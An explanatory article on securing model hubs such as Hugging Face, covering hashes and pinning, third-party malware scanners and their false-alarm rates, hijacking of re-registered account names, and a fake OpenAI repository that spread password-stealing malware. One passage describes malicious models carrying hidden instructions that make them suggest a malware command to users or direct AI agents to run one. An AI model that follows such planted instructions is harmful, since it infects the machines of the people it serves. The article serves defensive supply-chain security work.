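# Governance of Model Hubs That Host Verifiable Machine-Learning Models

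## What a model hub offers and what can be verified

A model hub is a service that stores machine-learning models under public names and lets people download them. Many hubs also run the models on request. A model consists of an architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, and weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Training a large model is expensive, so most developers start from one that someone else trained and published. Their products then depend on whatever the hub delivers under that model's name.

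Engineers have built several kinds of check to assure people about what they get from a model hub, and tend to call all of them verification. The checks are used to determine quite different things: whether a file is the one its publisher uploaded, who that publisher was, whether a particular model produced a particular output, and whether the model is safe to use.

The largest hub is Hugging Face. NVIDIA, the chipmaker that has agreed to buy it, says it has more than 18 million users, 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications, and that more than 200,000 companies use it. The front page of Hugging Face's own documentation instead lists over 2 million models, 1.5 million datasets and 1.5 million applications. The lower model count is probably older, since *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026)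 found 2,107,935 model repositories there. The dataset figures are harder to reconcile, because the same documentation page also mentions "over 500k public datasets" further down. The model totals all overstate the number of distinct models, because many repositories hold compressed or adapted versions of a few well-known ones.

ModelScope, which the Chinese company Alibaba runs, had 68,736 model repositories in the same study. OpenCSG, also Chinese, had 192,556. Some of these were copies, because OpenCSG's software has been able to mirror other hubs' repositories in bulk since 2024. Kaggle, a Google-owned site best known for data-science competitions, also distributes models. NVIDIA NGC is NVIDIA's catalogue of models and software for its processors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google each keep a model catalogue inside their cloud services, where customers pick a model and run it on rented machines.

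### From upload to use

A small image classifier, sgugger/custom-resnet50d, illustrates the steps. Hugging Face's *Loading models* uses it as an example. Its name gives the publisher's account before the slash and the model after it.

The publisher first creates a repository, a folder with a recorded history. Hugging Face records this history with Git, which programmers use to track changes to code. Each saved change is a commit, and the state of the folder after a commit is a revision. The publisher adds the weights, a configuration file with settings such as the number of layers, and usually a model card. The model card is a page where the publisher describes the model's purpose, limits and biases, and may include test results. The publisher can also gate the model, which requires users to request access before downloading it.

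Unlike most repositories, the one for custom-resnet50d also contains its own loading code. For common architectures, Transformers, the Hugging Face library that most users load models with, already includes the code that turns settings and weights into a working model. If a new architecture has parts that Transformers lacks, the publisher also has to supply the Python code. Siddiq and colleagues found such code in 36,697 repositories on Hugging Face, only 1.74% of the total but including prominent models. They illustrate the mechanism with DeepSeek-R1, a widely copied Chinese reasoning model.

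A user can fetch the model by name with a single line of code. The library downloads the configuration and the trained weights, builds the model with random weights, replaces them with the trained ones, and places the result in a processor's memory. The program can then do inference, which means running the model on an input, here a photograph, to get an output, here a label.

Loading a model can be dangerous because of its custom code or its weights. Custom code runs with the same rights as any other program the user starts, so Transformers does not run it unless the user sets trust_remote_code. PyTorch, the most common framework for training models, traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format that can execute commands while a program reads the file. Siddiq and colleagues cite earlier work that found pickle-based models in circulation that stole credentials or gave an attacker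 remote control of the victim's machine. Hugging Face recommends its own safetensors format instead, and Transformers loads the safetensors file whenever the repository has one.

### Hashes and pinning

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. SHA-256, a common method, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. "Hello" differs from it by a single bit, but its hash begins 185f8db3 and has no visible resemblance to the first. Anyone who has the file can repeat the computation, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same SHA-256 hash. Two people can therefore compare 64 characters instead of many gigabytes of weights.

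A large model is rarely a single file with one hash. An example in the Hugging Face guide has about 29 gigabytes of weights in six files, with an index that maps each group of weights to its file. A useful check has to cover all of these files as well as the configuration and code, because an attacker can change what the model does by editing the code without touching the weights. Git gives each commit a hash that depends on the contents of the whole folder and on the history before it. For custom-resnet50d, the guide uses the commit whose hash begins ed94a7c6.

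That hash lets a user pin the model, or request one exact revision. Without it, the user gets whatever the name points to at the time. According to the forum thread *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained*, the library records on the user's disk which commit the label "main" currently refers to, and stores each commit's files in a separate folder. When the publisher commits something new, "main" moves to the new commit, but the folders for earlier commits don't change. Software often uses "main" by default. For instance, the helper function in NVIDIA's *utils.hf download utils* takes the latest main branch from Hugging Face unless the caller names a revision.

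The value of a matching hash depends on where the reference hash came from. *Skills hf-cli*, Open Skill Index's copy of the guide to Hugging Face's command-line tool, lists a command that checks the files of a downloaded revision against their checksums. If those checksums also come from the hub, the check will catch a damaged download or a file altered on the user's disk, but not an intruder who controls the hub and changes both the file and its listed checksum. Pinning has a similar gap, because the user still relies on the hub to deliver the files that belong to the commit. A dependant (a person, organisation or system whose product uses a hosted model) can close the gap by recording the hashes of the files it tested and comparing every later download with them. Pinning also keeps out the publisher's corrections until somebody moves the pin.

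### Three ways of depending on a hub

Some dependants download a model once and keep the copy. If the hub fails, their product keeps working, and they lose only new downloads and updates. According to Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation*, the library has an offline setting that stops all calls to the hub. The library then reads only files already in its cache, the local store of earlier downloads, and reports an error if a file is missing. However, a dependant with its own copy won't learn that the publisher has withdrawn the model or warned about it unless it checks.

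Other products fetch the model by name every time the program starts. This is mostly harmless on a developer's laptop, since Hugging Face's *Manage huggingface_hub cache-system* describes one cache that all libraries on the machine share. Cloud software often starts on a fresh machine with an empty disk, so it has to download the model again. During a hub outage, programs that are already running keep running because the weights are in memory, but a program that crashes cannot restart, and a service cannot add machines when traffic rises.

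Such failures tend to be partial. On 13 April 2026, downloads of large files stalled for some users for about five and a half hours, and Hugging Face (2026) traced the problem to a fault in one Google Cloud region. A single repository can also fail while others work. In the forum thread *Repository-specific HTTP 503 when downloading nomic-ai/CodeRankEmbed* (2026), a user reported that even the model's small configuration file could not be fetched from several network locations, while three other models downloaded normally. The fault was gone by 22 July. Anyone who relies on the hub but checks only its general status could easily miss such an outage.

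The remaining option is to call a hosted service. The dependant sends an input and gets an output back, but never holds the weights, so if the service stops, the outputs stop at once. Here too, part of the service can fail while the rest keeps working. Before an upgrade on 30 July 2026, Hugging Face's *Scheduled maintenance* (2026) warned customers that they might be unable to create, change or pause a hosted model for five to ten minutes, while models already running would keep returning outputs. On 24 and 25 September, some jobs and applications that needed graphics processors failed to start for about 15 hours, according to the status notes collected in Pingoru's *Is Hugging Face down?*.

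Publishers also depend on the hub. As Hugging Face's *Scheduled maintenance* (2026) had announced, maintenance on 2 September 2026 put uploads at risk for a few minutes but did not affect downloads. So short an interruption hardly matters, but during a longer upload failure, users could still download a faulty model while its publisher could not replace it.

### Four questions that a check may settle

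Suppose that a shop uses custom-resnet50d to sort product photographs. It might want to know four things.

1. Is the file unchanged? The shop compares the hashes of its files with those it recorded when it tested the model. If they match, it has the same files, byte for byte. The match is no evidence about who made them.
2. Who published it? The account name is weak evidence, since a thief can take over an account. A digital signature is better, because it ties the files to an identity that holds a secret key. But a publisher with a perfectly genuine identity can release a bad model.
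3. Did this model produce this output? While the shop runs its own copy it can see for itself. Once it pays another company to run the model, that company could substitute a smaller or more heavily compressed version to save money, and the hash of the file on the hub would still be correct. Evidence has to come from the computation itself, for example a mathematical proof or a statement from a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that can attest which program it is running.
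4. Is the model safe, or accurate? The files may be intact, the signature valid and the computation faithful, and the model may still label a kettle as a handbag. Someone has to test it, on photographs like the shop's own.

An excellent test result is also no use to the shop if the file it downloads is not the one the evaluator tested. Given a trusted reference, a procedure can answer questions about files, signatures and computations with a definite yes or no. But safety and accuracy depend on how the model is used, and a test covers only the cases that someone thought to include.

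Attackers exploit the difference between these questions. Siddiq and colleagues describe three scenarios, and a different check fails in each. In the first, the attacker copies a harmless model, adds malicious code and uploads it under another account as an improved version. The files match the hashes in the attacker's repository because the user receives exactly what the attacker published. In the second, the attacker hijacks a respected publisher's account, so the account name and download count look trustworthy. A user who had pinned an earlier revision would be safe, and a signature would help unless the attacker had also obtained the signing key. In the third, someone alters the files in transit, on a mirror or in a local cache, while the original repository stays clean. Comparing hashes works well against this attack.

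### Where a third party can attach a check

Between the publisher's upload and the final output there are six points at which somebody other than the publisher can add a check.

| Point | Who runs the check | Can a dependant skip it? |
|---|---|---|
| Upload | The hub, or an outside company whose scanner the hub uses | No, but the dependant can ignore the result |
| Model page | An outside evaluator or the hub, which posts results there | Yes, by not reading the page |
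| Download | The dependant's software, or a mirror that its employer runs | Yes, unless the employer blocks every other route |
| Loading | The library on the dependant's machine | Usually, by changing a setting |
| Inference | The operator of the machine produces the evidence; the dependant or an auditor examines it | Yes, by leaving the evidence unexamined |
| Output | The dependant or the company that runs the model, with a filter | Yes for its own filter, no for one inside a hosted service |

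Dependants cannot inspect most of the checks that they cannot skip. Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* describes one such check, which scans every file at each commit, shows the result as a badge, and warns users if a file looks unsafe. A file with no badge may be waiting for its scan, or the scan may have failed. The badge appears on a web page, which a program that fetches the model by name never displays. A warning is therefore much more likely to reach a dependant if a person, rather than a script, downloads the model.

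When a user loads a model, the check runs on the user's own machine, which gives them control but also exposes them to faults in their own software. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported that one function in Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 downloaded a publisher's Python file and wrote it to disk before checking whether the user had consented to remote code.

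A dependant is least able to add its own check at inference. It can hash a file itself, but it cannot produce a proof about a computation on someone else's machine, so it needs the operator to provide one. It can filter outputs without the operator's cooperation. The shop could reject any label that isn't in its catalogue, whether it runs its own copy of the classifier or uses a hosted one, without knowing which model produced the label.

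## Malware scanning by outside companies on Hugging Face

Hugging Face scans the files its users upload and also lets outside security companies scan them and post their results on its pages. Protect AI joined in October 2024 and JFrog in March 2025. VirusTotal, which pools the results of dozens of antivirus programs, followed in October 2025.

Few other hubs have similar scanning. Siddiq and colleagues compared the documented safeguards of five hosting services in October 2025 and found that only Hugging Face scanned uploads automatically. OpenMMLab, which had 16 repositories, relied on human reviewers, while ModelScope, OpenCSG and PyTorch Hub documented no scanning. Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report in *ShadowPickle* that OpenCSG does use a scanner, but that it did not scan the test models they uploaded.

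All of these scanners look for files that could attack the computer that opens them. They do not test the model's answers.

### Why loading a model can run code

A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows one at a time to rebuild an object. Most of them only put numbers and text in place, but one kind fetches a function by name from the software on the user's machine, and another calls that function with whatever arguments the file supplies. Legitimate models need both kinds because Python often has to call a function to rebuild part of a network. An attacker can use the same two kinds to fetch and call a function that runs system commands. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* gives a harmless example, in which Python prints a planted message and then returns the data the user expected. If the planted code printed nothing, the file would appear to load normally.

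Formats other than pickle also have this problem. Keras, a framework for building models, has a component called a Lambda layer that stores arbitrary Python code inside the model. According to JFrog (2025), this code may run when the user loads the model or later, when the model makes a prediction. Configuration files can also be dangerous, because some libraries load additional code that these files specify. If an attacker persuades users to set trust_remote_code, the repository's own Python files will run, so the attacker doesn't need to hide anything in the weights.

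The safetensors format removes the risk that comes from the weights. PyTorch's *Safetensors* explains that a file in this format has a simple header followed by raw numbers. It contains no instructions, so reading it cannot run code. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format for Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* says that for older PyTorch files, "the best we can do is flag suspicious-looking files". Safetensors covers only the weights, however, so a repository that uses it can still contain malicious loading code.

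GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer, also stores data rather than program code, but attackers have still used it to spread malware. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports on malicious models that the security researcher Düzgün found on Hugging Face. In two repositories, the models loaded and chatted normally, but hidden instructions made them suggest a command in their replies. The malware started only if the user ran that command. In three others, the hidden instructions targeted AI agents, programs that let a language model run commands itself.

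Many popular Hugging Face repositories still contain pickle files. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, all with more than 1,000 downloads a month. They found 9,544 pickle-based files in 929 of the repositories, or 9.3%. OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM were among the publishers, and the most popular of these files had 7.2 million downloads a month.

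### What happens after an upload

Hugging Face says the scan that follows each commit can take a few minutes. The file is already on the site during the scan, so a user may download it before any result appears.

Hugging Face's own scanner combines ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program, with a tool called PickleScan. Cisco, which maintains ClamAV, has extended it to find malicious code in common model formats, so the description in *Pickle Scanning* of ClamAV as unable to detect pickle exploits is out of date. PickleScan reads a pickle file without loading it and lists the functions the file would import. The hub shows this list next to the file and highlights any entries that look suspicious. Hugging Face maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports on a best-effort basis, calls the scan "not 100% foolproof", and leaves it to users to decide whether a file is safe.

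A function's name is often poor evidence of what a model file uses it for. Python's getattr, for instance, fetches part of an object by name. YOLO models, which detect objects in images, use it to find the function that processes a picture. An attacker's file could use it to reach a function that runs system commands. A scanner that checks only names has to flag both the YOLO model and the attacker's file, or neither.

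Protect AI and JFrog both look further into the file, but they disagree about when to raise an alarm. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page about Protect AI, the company's Guardian product scans files in public repositories for exploits in pickle, Keras and other formats. According to Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned*, Guardian also unpacks compressed archives and treats any ability to run arbitrary code as unsafe, whatever the code seems to do, because attackers can disguise harmful code as something innocent. Protect AI also pays outside researchers to report new weaknesses in model files. It received more than 200 reports in the first six months and built them into the scanner.

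JFrog set out to reduce false alarms. Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner* page about JFrog notes that code inside model weights is not always malicious. JFrog's scanner extracts the code, decompiles it, and examines what it would do before labelling the file. It also reads the configuration files.

Hugging Face looks up a file's hash in VirusTotal's database and shows the result if VirusTotal has analysed that exact file before. This quickly identifies known malware but misses altered copies that VirusTotal has not analysed. Attackers already exploit this. Infosecurity Magazine's *Android RAT Uses Hugging Face to Host Malware* describes a group that used the hub to distribute malicious phone apps and uploaded a slightly different build about every 15 minutes. When the security company Bitdefender investigated, the repository was 29 days old and had more than 6,000 commits. Hugging Face took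 the files down after Bitdefender contacted it.

Each file's page shows the scanners' results. VirusTotal (2025) announced that each of its results links to a public report. Protect AI and JFrog publish longer explanations on their own sites, but JFrog shows the extracted code only to users of its own product. Hugging Face documents a warning to users about unsafe files, but no block on downloading them. The scanning companies offer blocking to their own customers. JFrog sells a proxy that sits between a company's staff and the hub and blocks models classified as high-risk. Protect AI includes automatic blocking in the paid version of Guardian.

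Hugging Face can also disable a whole repository, as it did in May 2026 with one that imitated a new OpenAI model, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). HiddenLayer, a security company, found that a script in the repository installed software that stole passwords and other data from Windows machines. The repository had topped the hub's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, though the attackers had probably inflated that count. The model card had instructions for users to run the script themselves, so safetensors weights would not have protected them.

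### Joining, disagreements and false alarms

A company that wants its scan results on the hub has to write to Hugging Face's security team. Hugging Face invites companies to do so without setting an accuracy requirement or any other condition, so it can choose which scanners to include.

Hugging Face redesigned its pages to show results from several scanners, but it describes no rule for combining them and names no one to settle disagreements. If Guardian marks a file as suspicious and JFrog finds it harmless, the user has to decide which to believe. One file on the hub seems to have been made to demonstrate this problem. An unknown user named it `THIS_MODEL_IS_BENIGN_ANY_DETECTION_IS_AN_FP.pkl`, where FP stands for false positive. Other scanners flagged it as unsafe, but JFrog extracted the code and concluded that they had reacted to an ordinary use of `getattr`.

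Some of these disagreements come from different meanings of "unsafe". *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between a file that can run code and a file that does something malicious. If a harmless model contains a small piece of custom code, Protect AI can reasonably flag it because the file can run code, while JFrog can just as reasonably clear it because the code does no harm. A user who sees only the two labels could easily conclude that one scanner is broken.

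A publisher whose file is wrongly flagged has few options. Hugging Face advises the owner of a flagged repository to remove the suspicious file, after which the repository appears as safe again. This makes sense for a malicious file, but if the flagged file is the model, the publisher would have to remove the model. *Pickle Scanning* also gives an e-mail address for questions about flags, although the wording is ambiguous and might refer to missed threats instead. Hugging Face doesn't promise to reply within a given time or describe an appeal process. In many cases the practical solution is to save the weights again as safetensors, which leaves a pickle scanner with nothing to flag. This only works if the model file contains nothing but numbers, and users of the old file have to switch to the new one.

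### How often the scanners are right

By 1 April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million repositories and found 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If each of those models has its own repository, about 3.7% of repositories had at least one issue. Protect AI did not say how many of these models were malicious. Its scanner, Guardian, flags code whatever its purpose, so the 51,700 figure is best read as a count of models that can run code.

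JFrog examined the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe and judged more than 96% of them to be false alarms. It also counted over 28,000 models marked as suspicious, including a legitimate one with 3 million downloads a month. JFrog was advertising a competing scanner at the time, so its judgement of what counts as a false alarm deserves some caution.

Qin and colleagues, who are academics but also present their own scanner, reached a similar result. The hub had scan results for 8,859 of their pickle files and labelled 5,840 as safe, 2,998 as "caution" and 21 as unsafe. They then ran PickleScan on 706 files that they considered clean, and it flagged 177 (25.1%). That total of 706 equals the 21 files labelled unsafe plus the 685 pickle files for which the hub had no result, so all 21 unsafe labels were apparently wrong. The repositories were popular ones, where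 malware is least likely, and the labels may well be more accurate for obscure ones.

The 685 files without a result are also a problem, since they make up 7% of the pickle files in the sample. To measure how often scanners fail to reach a conclusion, Lan and colleagues built 135 groups of artificial test files, 70 malicious and 65 harmless. ModelScan, an open-source tool from Protect AI, reached a conclusion on only 67 of the groups, though all 67 conclusions were correct. ModelAudit, another open-source tool, reached one on all 135, but it flagged 60 of the 65 harmless groups along with all 70 malicious ones. It would probably flag a smaller share of harmless real models, because Lan and colleagues deliberately put custom code into many of the harmless test files.

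They also tried combining the scanners and counting an alarm from any one of them. Adding ModelScan and a third tool to ModelAudit changed nothing, and the combination still flagged 60 harmless groups. False alarms could not have fallen, since another scanner can only add alarms under this rule. Requiring two scanners to agree would reduce false alarms, but it would also let through any malicious file that only one of them recognises. In DEVOPSdigest's *JFrog Integrates with Hugging Face*, JFrog claims to have found 25 malicious models that no other scanner on the hub had identified.

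Scanners do much worse against someone who is trying to evade them. Pradhan and colleagues made 3,000 malicious models designed to evade detection and tested each with five openly available tools. The tools missed the malicious model in 7,280 of the 15,000 tests, or 48.5%. Two tools caught none of the models. A third caught them all but also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 clean models, which makes its alarms nearly worthless. The most accurate tool runs the model and monitors its behavior. It caught 2,681 and raised no false alarms, but running a model takes more computing power than reading its file and must be done in an isolated environment. Some of the researchers' models also passed all of Hugging Face's scanners.

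These results are weak evidence about how well scanners catch ordinary malware. The same two tools that caught none of the 3,000 each caught 84 of 85 malicious models that earlier researchers had collected from Hugging Face. The new attacks also required the victim to follow extra instructions from the publisher, not just load the file. Scanning seems to work well against attackers who reuse known methods, but it offers much less protection against one who can test a file with the public tools and keep changing it until none of them flags it.

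Custom loading code is a larger gap. Siddiq and colleagues ran ClamAV, PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories they had collected, and none of the four reported anything in the Python code that runs when a user loads a model. Most of these tools inspect model files, so the lack of findings is not evidence that the code was clean. The researchers therefore ran general-purpose code checkers as well. One of them, Bandit, found at least one weakness in 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories with custom code, but most of its findings were minor style issues. A search for known malware patterns had matches in 7% of the repositories, and 83% of those matches were for a file format used in 3D graphics. The study found plenty of careless code but did not establish how much of the code is malicious.

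### Blocking or warning

Because malicious models are rare, most of the alarms from even an accurate scanner can be false. Consider a hypothetical hub with 3 million models, of which 1,000 are malicious. A scanner that catches 95% of the malicious models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones would raise 950 correct alarms and 29,990 false ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
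| Malicious | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Clean | about 30,000 | about 2,969,000 | 2,999,000 |

Only 950 of the roughly 31,000 warnings, or about 3%, are right. The scanner is still useful, because one in 33 flagged models is malicious, compared with one in 3,000 of all models and about one in 59,000 of those not flagged. For a careful user, a warning is worth taking seriously even though it is probably wrong.

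Nobody knows how many models on Hugging Face are malicious. Düzgün found five malicious repositories among 3.27 million, with 2,428 downloads in total, though a search for other kinds of attack would presumably find more. If the hypothetical hub had 100 malicious models instead of 1,000, only 0.3% of its warnings would be correct.

Even a more accurate scanner can raise mostly false alarms when few models are malicious. Qin and colleagues tested their scanner on 92 malicious and 959 clean models. It caught every malicious model and flagged 0.7% of the clean ones, so about 93% of its alarms were correct. But almost one in eleven of the test models was malicious. On the invented hub, where malicious models are much rarer, the same scanner would raise about 21,000 false alarms and 1,000 correct ones, so fewer than 5% of its alarms would be correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, a scanner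 that catches 95% of malicious models could flag only about 0.03% of the clean ones.

Blocking every flagged model would cut off 30,000 clean models to stop 950 malicious ones. Products that fetch a blocked model by name would fail the next time they started. The hub would also need people to hear appeals. At 15 minutes per model, reviewing each flagged model once would take more than 7,700 hours.

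A wrong warning does far less damage than a wrong block, but warnings also protect users less, because they don't reach scripts that download models and people may stop paying attention to them. JFrog argues that the number of "suspicious" labels on Hugging Face has already taught users to ignore them. Users may also misunderstand what they are agreeing to. Siddiq and colleagues read about 600 online discussions about loading custom code and found many developers who thought that trust_remote_code only gave permission to load descriptive data.

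A hub could reasonably block a narrower set of files, such as exact copies of confirmed malware or repositories that a person has examined. Broad blocking makes more sense inside a company. At the hypothetical false alarm rate, a company that uses 300 models from the hub should expect about three wrong blocks, which one employee could check in an afternoon. The company can also decide how much inconvenience to accept without imposing that choice on the hub's other users.

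Users can also block dangerous files as they load them. PyTorch now does this by default, with a restricted loader that accepts only functions on an approved list. Trail of Bits offers a similar check in its open-source tool Fickling, which takes one line of code to switch on, according to the company's *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025). An approved list removes the need to work out whether a file is malicious, but it can still let some attacks through, as the tests by Pradhan and colleagues showed, and it also blocks harmless models. *PickleBall* (2025) examined 1,426 repositories with pickled models and found that 219 (15%) contained function calls that PyTorch's loader blocks. To use one of these models, a user has to approve the missing functions or turn the protection off.

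## Re-registered account names on Hugging Face

Software usually requests a model from Hugging Face by the publisher's account name and the model's name, as in sgugger/custom-resnet50d. If the publisher deletes the account, its name can become available to anyone. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, showed how an attacker can exploit this. They registered the names of deleted accounts, uploaded their own models under the old model names, and found that Google's and Microsoft's cloud services ran these in place of the originals.

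### How a name changes hands

Saraf and Balassiano explain the attack with an invented company, DentalAI, whose model toothfAIry finds cavities in dental images. Other companies' software fetches the model as DentalAI/toothfAIry. When DentalAI deletes its account, these requests fail with a "not found" error. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model called toothfAIry. The requests succeed again but now fetch the malicious model, and a developer who had noticed the failure could easily assume it was an outage.

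Suppose another company buys DentalAI, moves its toothfAIry model to its own account and deletes the old account. Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, so existing software keeps working and its developers have no reason to update the name. But the redirect stops as soon as somebody registers DentalAI again and creates a new toothfAIry there. SC Media's *Hugging Face model namespace reuse poses AI supply chain risk* points out that this kind of takeover is less likely to arouse suspicion, because there is no downtime.

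Hugging Face intends new repositories to replace redirects. In *How to prevent automatic redirection of repo url*, a user called patrickramos complained that an old redirect still applied after they created a new repository under a name they had used before. The reply on Hugging Face's behalf attributed this to the browser's cache and mentioned a change that should fix the problem permanently. Replacing the redirect makes sense when the same person owns both repositories, but a stranger's new repository also replaces it.

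The security company Legit Security had warned Hugging Face about redirects in 2023. Its *Tens of Thousands of Developers Were Potentially Impacted by the Hugging Face* attack report describes how researchers collected old model names from archived copies of the site and checked which ones now redirected elsewhere. They found tens of accounts whose former names an attacker could take. One account, whose models had more than 250,000 downloads in total, had changed its name from sberbank-ai to ai-forever. The researchers registered the old name themselves.

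### The Vertex AI and Azure catalogues

Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry take many of the models in their catalogues from Hugging Face. Saraf and Balassiano found several models in each catalogue that customers could still deploy even though the author's Hugging Face account no longer existed.

Google put a green check mark next to some of these models. The mark means Google has verified that the model can run on Vertex AI. It doesn't cover the publisher or the files, though a customer could easily think it does.

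To test Vertex AI, the researchers registered the account name of one of the missing authors and uploaded a model with hidden code that connected back to their own servers. When Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers could run commands in its container, the isolated environment that held it. Google had limited what this container could reach. The same method worked on Azure and gave them the permissions of the customer's endpoint, the service that runs the model and returns its outputs. They describe this as an initial point of access to the customer's Azure environment. They removed the hidden code after each test and report no case of a criminal using the technique.

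An attacker could do harm without hidden code by replacing toothfAIry with a model that contains only numerical weights, passes every malware scan, and fails to detect cavities.

Besides the two cloud companies, Kaggle also listed several models whose author names were available to register. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing program code, the researchers found thousands of projects, including some well-known ones, that referred to such models. In some projects the name was a default setting that users may never have seen.

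### Responses and the current rule

Saraf and Balassiano reported the problem to Google in February 2025. Google now scans its catalogue daily for models whose author has disappeared, marks them "verification unsuccessful", and stops customers from deploying them. An attacker who registers the name before the next scan may still go undetected if the scan only looks for missing authors. The researchers do not say whether Google also checks for a change of owner.

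Saraf and Balassiano also notified Microsoft and Hugging Face, but they mention no change by either company. In September 2025, they wrote that the risk still existed. SecurityWeek's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* likewise mentions no change except Google's scans.

Hugging Face told Legit Security in 2023 that it already had an internal mechanism for popular names. According to The Information's *Watch Out for Model Hijacking*, the mechanism automatically retired the old names of the most popular models and left the rest for staff to handle. It had not caught sberbank-ai, which Hugging Face blocked by hand after Legit Security's report.

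Hugging Face appears to have no published rule on whether someone else can take a deleted account's name. Its *Repository Settings* page explains who may rename or transfer a repository but does not mention the reuse of account names. In the 2026 forum thread *How to change your username*, a user who had searched the documentation could not find out whether Hugging Face keeps an organisation's old name as a redirect after a rename, or for how long. The names of inactive accounts seem safer, because Hugging Face replied in *Claiming inactive username* that it does not remove inactive accounts or transfer their names.

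The best available evidence comes from two sets of tests, in 2023 and 2025, which showed that outsiders could register abandoned names unless Hugging Face had blocked them. Hugging Face may have tightened its practice since then without announcing it, but downstream users have no published promise to rely on.

### Pinning

A dependant can protect itself by pinning, which takes one extra argument in the code that fetches the model. Hugging Face's documentation gives this example, for the settings file of a Google model that summarises text:

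```
hf_hub_download(
    repo_id="google/pegasus-xsum",
    filename="config.json",
    revision="4d33b01d79672f27f001f6abade33f22d993b151",
)
```

The last argument is the commit hash, which must be the full 40 characters because the library does not accept the common seven-character abbreviation. The library does accept the name of a branch or a tag, which is a label such as "v1.0" that a publisher attaches to a commit, but these names give much weaker protection. As Hugging Face's library guide shows, whoever controls the repository can create and delete tags and branches, so a newcomer could attach the same label to a malicious commit.

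A repository created under a re-registered name normally won't contain the commit that a dependant pinned, so the download fails. An attacker who had saved the original repository could upload its whole history and make the pinned request work again, but the dependant would then get the original files. In both cases, the dependant doesn't receive the attacker's model as long as the hub's operator is honest.

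Pinning has drawbacks. If the original publisher deletes the repository, the pinned revision disappears too, and a program that starts on a fresh machine will fail. To get the publisher's corrections, someone has to notice each one, test the new revision and change the hash, for every model the program uses.

Users who keep their own copy of a repository avoid the failures but can still miss corrections. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* describes a menu option that duplicates a repository into the user's own account almost instantly. The duplicate does not keep the original's Git history, so its commits have new hashes and anyone who depends on it has to record a new pin. A company can also route all staff downloads through its own server. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* shows how to do this without changing any programs, by changing the web address that the Hugging Face library contacts.

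### Who should bear the cost

| Remedy | Who acts | Who bears the cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never reissue an account name | Hub | People who want the name later | New names that resemble a known publisher's |
| Retire the old account/model combination | Hub | The account's new owner, who cannot reuse that model name | A newcomer who poses as the old publisher with new models |
| Redirect old names | Hub | Hub, which has to maintain the redirects | Anyone who takes the old name |
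| Verify organisations | Hub | Hub staff, and publishers who have to prove who they are | Programs, which do not see the label |
| Remove models with missing authors | Catalogue operator | The operator, and customers who lose the model | A takeover between two scans |
| Pin a revision | Each dependant | Developers, who have to review updates | Later corrections |
| Keep a copy | Each dependant | The dependant, for storage and upkeep | Withdrawals and warnings |

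The hub can fix the reuse of names with a single change, which would protect all the projects that depend on it and take far less work than fixing each one separately. Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0* reports that 3,000 packages on PyPI, the main catalogue of Python software, and more than 200,000 repositories on GitHub depend on its download library. If protection depends on pinning, the maintainers of all these projects have to find every model name in their code and keep the hashes up to date. Many will not, and the harm may fall on people who use their software and have never heard of the model.

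Retiring every account name forever has drawbacks, because good names are scarce and somebody could use them up by registering and deleting thousands of accounts. GitHub has a compromise for container images, which are programs packaged with everything they need to run. According to GitHub's *Renaming an organization*, anyone can claim an organisation's old name after it changes. But according to its *Username reference*, when an account changes its name, GitHub permanently retires the full former name of every public image with more than 5,000 downloads. A newcomer who claims the account name therefore cannot recreate the addresses of those images, which other people's software still requests.

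Hugging Face could also retire old model names, ideally with a much lower threshold or none. A model with 200 downloads might be part of a medical product, and reserving its old address would only require the account's new owner to choose a different model name. People who use a model would still have reason to pin its version, because retiring old names offers no protection if an attacker takes over an existing account.

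Verification helps with a different problem, people mistaking one organisation for another. In *Practicalities of Malicious Models*, 5stars217 (2024), a security researcher who has used malicious models in authorised tests, says such attacks are practical mainly because an attacker can set up a Hugging Face organisation that engineers take for a real company's. Hugging Face shows a "Verified" label on some organisations' pages, including its own. Looking for the label can help people avoid some impostors, but its absence is weak evidence of fraud because most small publishers are honest and don't have one. Digital signatures could let software check a publisher's identity automatically.

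### The false OpenAI repository

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its address on Hugging Face is openai/privacy-filter. The password-stealing copy that reached the top of the trending list in May had the address Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The attackers did not need an abandoned name, so retiring old names would not have stopped them.

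HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says that the repository's model card was copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, including a link to OpenAI's document about the model. Only the instructions for use were different. They pointed to a script that first simulated training a model, then called a function that switched off a security check on web connections, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site, and ran it. The function was named `_verify_checksum_integrity`, which made it look like a comparison of hashes.

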